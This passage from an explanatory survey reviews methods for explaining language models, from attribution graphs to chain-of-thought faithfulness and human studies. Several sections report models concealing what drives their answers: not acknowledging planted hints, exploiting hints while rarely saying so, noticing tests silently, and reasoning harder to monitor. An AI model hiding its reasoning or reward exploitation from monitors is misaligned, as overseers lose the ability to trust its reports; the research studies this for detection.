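With attention fixed, the effects on a feature add up, much like the four pattern weights in the sausage review. If a "Texas" feature has a value of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to that feature. Here, though, the reader has to follow several layers of such sums, and the features' names are only as accurate as the labelling.

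Lindsey and colleagues used this method on a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested its findings on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer. The feature attributions described earlier could not have shown this, because the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

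In a rhyming couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half the poems, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan ahead or that the transcoder misses some of the features.

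The tests often confirm the direction of an effect better than its details. For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the tens digit but ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

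### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, based on their own judgement rather than a test, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Many failures come from fixing the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter next to the correct option but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The model made that selection through attention, which the method does not explain because it holds the attention weights fixed.

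Error nodes also kept the researchers from tracing why the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs show only active features by default, so they can miss a case in which the model answers because something has switched off a feature for "can't answer".

Making a graph readable also removes part of the explanation. The researchers measured completeness on a scale where 1 means that labelled or labellable features account for all the important inputs in the graph and error nodes for none. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning had this effect:

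| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the real model in a different way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the real model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments. When they made the same changes to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

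So a graph's faithfulness depends partly on how far apart two features are. The researchers also usually altered whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so their successful experiments support the main steps of an explanation better than its individual connections.

### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph is a local explanation, but the labels on its features are global claims about what those features represent. The graph for Dallas shows that a "Texas" feature mattered to one answer. It doesn't show that the model will use the same steps for every city, and the feature may have a different role in other contexts. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds mainly to law and government in the state, which have little bearing on the name of its capital.

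Part of each connection between features stays the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these constants virtual weights, and in principle a list of them would describe the whole replacement model. Most of the large ones are useless, because millions of features share the same activations and many strongly connected pairs are never active together. When the researchers ranked the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest had no clear relation to games.

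Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the list much more sensible. But this hides cases where one feature prevents another from activating, since the two are seldom active together. Keeping only the features active on addition problems worked better. Most connections then made sense, and features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for numbers ending in 5. For now, a readable global account of this kind is realistic for a narrow task but not for a whole language model.

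### Reading activations as words

Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

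Several newer methods turn activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. The English description replaces the sparse autoencoder's feature list, and the explanation is local because it describes a single activation.

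The descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation where the model could infer it from context. A search for the hidden assumption about women would need something similar. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method also helped find cases in which the model's activations represented the conversation as a test but its answers did not mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

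Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction of the activation, but it does not explicitly reward faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how both copies first train on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also teach the first copy to summarise the text instead of reporting what the model is doing with it. Either kind of description could be enough to identify the activation.

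One experiment counts against the simplest version of this worry. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations in the style of word analogies. The resulting activations correspond to no actual text, yet their descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. The researchers also found that an autoencoder usually still works after light additional training of the model it describes, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tried.

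The descriptions can still be incomplete or factually wrong, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out, so a good test needs facts that someone can check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses, among other things, English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. It asks the model about the writer in 32 different ways and compares the answers with what the model can infer from descriptions of its own activations. If the descriptions lead to more accurate answers, they contain information that the model does not give when asked directly.

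The Jacobian lens is a simpler method that estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the output, averages the estimates over many tokens, and uses the result to read out the concepts represented at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readouts. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary.

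### Access and expertise

Every method in this section needs access to the model's internals, whereas deleting words from a prompt requires only its outputs. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have that access. These internal methods differ in how much preparation they take.

| Method | Preparation | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples and a regression | A score for one property |
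| Sparse autoencoder | Training on a large set of activations, then labelling | Thousands or millions of features |
| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder, then a separate graph for each output | Dozens or hundreds of linked features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | A written description of each activation |
| Jacobian lens | Averaging over many tokens | Words for each layer and token |

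Outsiders can avoid some of this work by studying models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for several such models, with a website for exploring the graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for popular open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their lenses.

Free tools still require skill. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes time to learn. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but experiments to confirm it take more time. This is reasonable for a developer investigating a serious fault or a debugger, who may then repair the model by removing features. It is far too slow for an end user with a queue of outputs to accept or reject.

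Other professions have so far shown little interest in internal explanations. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language systems and found that those from outside the field rarely explained internal components. Methods such as LIME and SHAP were more common in those papers, probably because the software is easy to use. A physician, for example, would want to know why the model reached its conclusion about one patient, and a graph of 55 features would explain that poorly. A probe could still help end users indirectly by triggering a warning they can understand without knowing about activations.

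Explanations based on internal features are less useful to learners than to researchers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining many approximate features in parallel, which is interesting to a researcher but doesn't help a child learn arithmetic.

Expert evaluators can use internal methods to look for hidden problems, but cannot yet use them to declare a model safe. Lindsey and colleagues think their graphs would very likely miss the computation that matters in a safety audit. If an audit with these graphs found nothing wrong, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model was not dangerous.

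## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A user can get an explanation from a language model within seconds by asking for one, without access to its activations or training in how to read a graph. This makes a deep model about as easy to read as a short list of weights. But the model writes the explanation the way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. The reader therefore has more reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful.

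### Reasoning, justification and self-description

Before a language model labels the sausage review as positive, it may write out its reasoning, going through the review phrase by phrase. This text is called a chain of thought, and reasoning models are language models trained to write it at length. Because the chain of thought comes before the label, it can affect the label. It can still be unfaithful, because the network may have determined the label before writing anything, or may be using a clue that the chain of thought never mentions.

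The model generates its justification after the label, so the justification can't have affected the label. A sensible reason is a likely continuation of the conversation whether or not it was the real reason. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one rather than the parallel calculation shown in its attribution graph.

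A model can also make a general statement about itself, such as "I give more weight to complaints about hygiene than about price". This is a global explanation. The model usually has no record of its past outputs, so it may describe AI assistants in general instead. Most research concerns reasoning and justifications, which are local explanations.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation affects the accuracy of its predictions, so the answer it explains may not be the one it would have given without the request.

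### Planting a hint

One way to test the reasoning is to give the model a reason that the researcher knows about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

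faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers changed to the hinted option

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when hints had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length does not indicate greater faithfulness.

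These rates are low, but models without such training seem to do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters explained very little of the variation. A second method, which looked for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models, gave 82.6% overall. The two methods disagreed much more about some hints than others:

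| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this option" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

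Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the other method accepted any matching keyword. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion, claims to set it aside and then arrives at the professor's answer could pass the keyword test and fail Sonnet's. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model all contributed to the difference. A model's faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judging method used.

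The model's final answer reveals less than its reasoning does. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may omit the hint only because they are short. Either way, an end user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

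Hint tests work only on models that follow the hints, and newer models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a vanishing signal and notes that Anthropic said in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints and looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

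### When the model cannot do without writing

A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that low faithfulness scores on such hints are weak evidence about complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage, for which a model would probably need to write down intermediate steps. METR tested this by making the hints harder.

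The researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They removed the multiple-choice options to prevent guessing. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to decipher. In one, a note attached to a software change gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also measured how well each model could decipher a clue without writing anything.

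The researchers used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the reasoning must either acknowledge the clue or show every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. In 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write to use the clue, the researchers found only three plausible failures. When they required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

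METR also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. This detector correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, so reasoning can reveal the use of a clue even when it doesn't mention it. This is strong evidence that the text is useful for monitoring, but the false alarms matter when the behaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case.

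The models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them. The prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. The results held up when the researchers made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning.

METR's argument weakens as models need less written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI report, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when they predict text better before further training or have certain changes in design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over what its chain of thought contains, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor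 through their reasoning. Lindsey's remark that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing them out fits this trend.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to stop it partway and make the model answer at once. If the answer matches the one the model would have given at the end, the remaining text didn't change it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point, they also used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations and asked another language model whether the text had yet indicated an answer.

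On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the text indicated it. The researchers call this performative reasoning, because the text still reads like deliberation after the model's answer is settled. They measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, this was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on hard graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on the hard questions was more performative than DeepSeek-R1's.

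Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly improved the model's answer or its confidence. A single sentence usually moved the model to its final answer, after which it kept writing. On average, that sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the text for one of Google's Gemma models and 43% to 68% for the smaller GPT-OSS model, depending on the task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), using a different measure, finds that the text stops mattering later, typically 70% to 85% of the way through.

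Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence left the answer unchanged in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The model often questioned or rechecked its answer in the later sentences, but this had little effect. Double-checking at the end of a long chain of thought is therefore not evidence that the answer was ever in doubt.

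Boppana and colleagues seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about such language. They found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed large changes in the model's confidence. But they could not consistently show that the two happened at the same moment. A response that contains "wait" may therefore include a large change in the model's confidence, but at a different point from that word.

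Editing tests can overstate how much the last steps of reasoning matter if the model is copying a stated answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school maths problems, most of which ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, which would suggest that the last steps matter most. When the answer line alone was removed beforehand, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, because the model had mostly been copying the answer. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, models with seven billion parameters almost always got the problem wrong, while a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

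The same problem could affect Scalena and colleagues' study, because the decisive sentence may be the first to state the answer. If so, their result would still show that later text changes little, but it would be weaker evidence about where the model worked out the answer.

When a model keeps its answer after its written reasoning is edited, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, in which case it was using the reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models are mostly robust to such edits. In *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), small models lose 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the reasoning contains arithmetic errors, and larger models lose much less. This could mean that larger models rely less on the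 text or that they are better at repairing it. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points to a related problem with an influential 2023 measure of how much a model depends on its reasoning to produce an answer. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will seem unfaithful on this measure.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check its explanations against them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which probes, applied before a model had written any reasoning, predicted its use of a hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole chain of thought did. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turn the activations at each token into words and train a classifier on the result to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. These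 checks require access and expertise, which self-explanation seemed to make unnecessary.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation can also be tested by what it lets a reader predict. Mayne and colleagues did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
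2. A second model sees the question, the answer and a similar question that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
3. It predicts the first model's answer to the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the altered question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The altered questions came from real datasets, so the combinations of details were realistic. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

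normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalised gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11% to 37% when averaged over 7,000 pairs of questions and five predicting models. The conclusion was the same when the chain of thought was used instead of the justification. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports positive results, according to Mayne and colleagues.

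Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%. The gain from the explanations was 35.6%, so most of the gap has some other cause.

About 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation was clear and principled, but it didn't mention the victims' sex, which had changed the decision. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes cases, at 43%.

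Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. The models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from another model, written without any knowledge of the first model's internals, still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

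A high score also doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one would score well because someone who follows that procedure gets the same sums, even though the model computes them differently. The test has also covered only yes-or-no decisions so far, with language models as the predictors.

### Training models to report on themselves

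To train a model to explain itself accurately, a developer needs cases where the real reason is known. For example, a developer could train a model to choose restaurants with service counting twice as much as price, ask it how much each one matters, and reward answers close to two to one. The developer could then test the model's explanations of decisions whose weights nobody had chosen.

Mayne and colleagues cite several studies in which training helped models describe internal information more accurately. One uses "confessions" to train for honesty. Another, which *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also draws on, reports that models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions and get better at this with training. A third trains models to mention in their chain of thought when they are exploiting a flaw in how they are scored.

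*Counterfactual Simulation Training* turns the prediction test into a training method. This is attractive because nobody needs to know the model's real reason, only whether the explanation predicts its behaviour. But the model could also earn the reward by changing its behaviour to fit simple explanations. That might suit someone who wants a predictable model, although it would not show that the model had become better at reporting complicated reasons.

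Training that rewards only the right outcome may not make a model's explanations more faithful. Young reports that in Anthropic's experiments, when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Mayne and colleagues found signs in one family of open models that explanations become more faithful over the later stages of training. They think training on self-reports may carry over to explanations in general, but it is still uncertain whether this works when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

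### Reasons to check and reasons to discuss

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so. The paper disputes this view of chain of thought because a chain can look like an explanation and still be unfaithful.

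Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the objection with an invented clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain need a heart specialist the same day. It uses a shallow model:

score = 1.0 if the heart tracing is abnormal + 1.0 if troponin is high + 0.5 if the patient is over 65 − 1.0 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart

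A patient who scores at least 2 is referred urgently. An older patient with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. If a test then shows a high level of troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, the score rises to 2.5. The patient is referred, and everyone in the clinic can see what changed and why.

The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would reverse its recommendation, it mentions a normal troponin result and a less worrying tracing. When she asks about troponin alone, it says that this depends on the overall picture. Each reply is reasonable, but unlike the weights, neither determines what the answer would be if a particular fact changed. Pafla and colleagues limit the criticism to open-ended chat that gives users nothing stable to check or edit, and they don't conclude that shallow models are always better.

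Herrewijnen and colleagues share many of these doubts but propose judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor would decide. Different models could generate arguments for different views, which would make their disagreement useful. A model could also put the output of a more faithful method, such as feature attributions, into plain language, provided that the wording is checked against the original scores.

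Herrewijnen and colleagues want readers to treat self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts, but they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Both claims can be right, depending on what the reader needs to know. A doctor can check the statement "the troponin level is high" against the patient's record. If it is true, it is worth considering even if it played no part in the model's recommendation. A developer can't tell from the explanation whether the model relied on the patient's age, and should test this by changing the age and running the model again.

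## People as evaluators of explanations

Researchers sometimes compare explanation methods by asking evaluators which explanations they like best, but more often they give people a task, such as guessing the model's output, and compare how well people do with each method. The choice of task matters because a method that does best on one task may do no better than random highlights on another.

### Nine methods and three tasks

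In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this by comparing nine methods on their convolutional networks for Amazon reviews and arXiv abstracts. Two baselines picked words or short phrases at random. LIME picked single words. LRP and DeepLIFT each had one version for words and one for phrases. DeepLIFT is similar to LRP and traces how the output differs from the output for a blank text. Grad-CAM-Text used gradients to find influential phrases, and the last method took phrases from the surrogate decision trees that imitated the networks.

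Each method supplied up to three words or phrases as evidence for a label. People then used the evidence in three tasks:

1. Choose the better model. People saw a text to which a good network and a worse one had given the same label, with each network's evidence highlighted. They picked the network that seemed more reasonable.
2. Guess the label. People saw only the evidence for a confident prediction and said which label the text most likely had. An answer counted as right if it matched the network's label, even when the network was wrong.
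3. Settle an uncertain case. People saw the network's probabilities and the evidence for and against its label, but not the text. They had to work out the correct label.

Right answers scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if not, while wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5 respectively. In the first two tasks, people could also state no preference, which scored 0. For each task and dataset, the researchers used 100 texts, half of which the networks had labelled wrongly. For the reviews, they used 367 crowd workers, and three people answered each question. The abstracts required some subject knowledge, so the researchers recruited 121 graduates and postgraduate students, and one person answered each question.

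| Method | Better model: Amazon | Better model: arXiv | Guess label: Amazon | Guess label: arXiv | Uncertain case: Amazon | Uncertain case: arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
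| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

On Amazon reviews, no method was clearly better than random highlights at showing which model was better. The crowd workers hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the abstracts, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right, but −0.01 and −0.10 when both were wrong.

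Some of the difficulty came from how people judge evidence. When two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. This probably hurt the decision trees, because the better network's tree usually picked out fewer phrases. Some participants also marked down highlights that ran across the end of a sentence, although this is unrelated to the network's quality.

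LIME helped people guess the label best, although on the Amazon reviews its lead over Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees was not significant. In an accurate network, the words whose removal lowers the label's probability tend to be words that people also associate with the label. Random phrases from the abstracts, used as a baseline, scored 0.29, slightly more than the word versions of LRP and DeepLIFT, presumably because a few technical terms often reveal the subject.

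In the uncertain cases, most methods averaged close to zero. Most people seem to have accepted the network's label whatever evidence they saw. Someone who always did so, without confidence, would score 0.5 when the network was right and −0.5 when it was wrong. On the Amazon reviews, for example, LIME scored 0.50 and −0.45, while random words scored 0.53 and −0.43. Because random words scored about the same, LIME's scores don't show that its explanations helped with correct predictions or did harm with wrong ones.

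The phrase version of LRP did better on the abstracts, with 0.60 on correct predictions and −0.26 on wrong ones, compared with 0.29 and −0.25 for random phrases. It sometimes helped because its evidence for a wrong label was unconvincing. The network classified one computer science abstract as probably about physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning. The participant confidently chose computer science, to which the network had given a probability of only 0.07. LIME tends to find convincing words for both sides, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this may have left people undecided.

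### Predicting the output for a new text

People who guess a label from the evidence for that same label may learn nothing about how the model treats other texts. Simulatability tests avoid this by asking them to predict outputs that the explanations do not cover. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two such tests. The forward test had four steps:

1. People study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
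2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new texts.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new texts again.

Any improvement should come from the explanations, since the only other change is practice. In the counterfactual test, people saw a text, the model's prediction for it and an edited version, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. In both tests, the researchers balanced the examples so that someone who always gave the correct label would match the model's output only half the time.

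Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. They worked with two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted people's income from a table of personal details. Besides LIME, the study included Anchor, which finds words that almost guarantee the prediction, and a prototype model, which shows a similar training example. The decision boundary method edits the text step by step until the label changes, and the composite explanation combines all four.

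On film reviews, people predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly before they saw any explanations.

| Method | Change in accuracy on text, in percentage points | Average rating on text, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are 9 to 13 points, so the study could have missed a useful effect. LIME improved accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and prototypes improved it by 10 points in the counterfactual test with the text and income data combined. These were the only significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one on average.

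One failure shows what the explanations lacked. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it gave no hint of what the model would do. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that the label would stay the same. In fact it became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct. (The edited text included the phrase "vibrant with devoid events", which no real reviewer would write.)

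Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to make the task easier. They had 173 crowd workers study classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with a test review after every two training reviews. Participants first guessed the classifier's label, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident without changing the experience the guest described. They could see the effect of each edit immediately. Explanations appeared only during training.

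For BERT, one of the classifiers, the researchers tried LIME, integrated gradients, and highlights based on the weights of a linear surrogate that agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. One group also saw a global explanation listing the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

| Explanation of BERT during training | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews edited so that the label changed |
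|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Highlights from the surrogate and the list of words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Even the exact weights of a linear classifier, which are perfectly faithful, raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.5%. But people who had seen the list of words were much better at changing BERT's label, a statistically significant difference. They had learned some words that influence BERT without learning how it combines them. If the study had measured only the guesses, every explanation would have seemed useless. The result also suggests that a global explanation, even one from an imperfect surrogate, can prepare people for new texts better than a series of local ones.

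### How readers misread highlights

Part of the problem may be that people do not take in the scores an explanation shows them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short reviews in which darker red marked words that had supposedly mattered more to a model. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model. The researchers assigned the colours at random so that they could separate the effect of colour from that of the words themselves.

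Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. Among words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, so people seem to have partly reported which words mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

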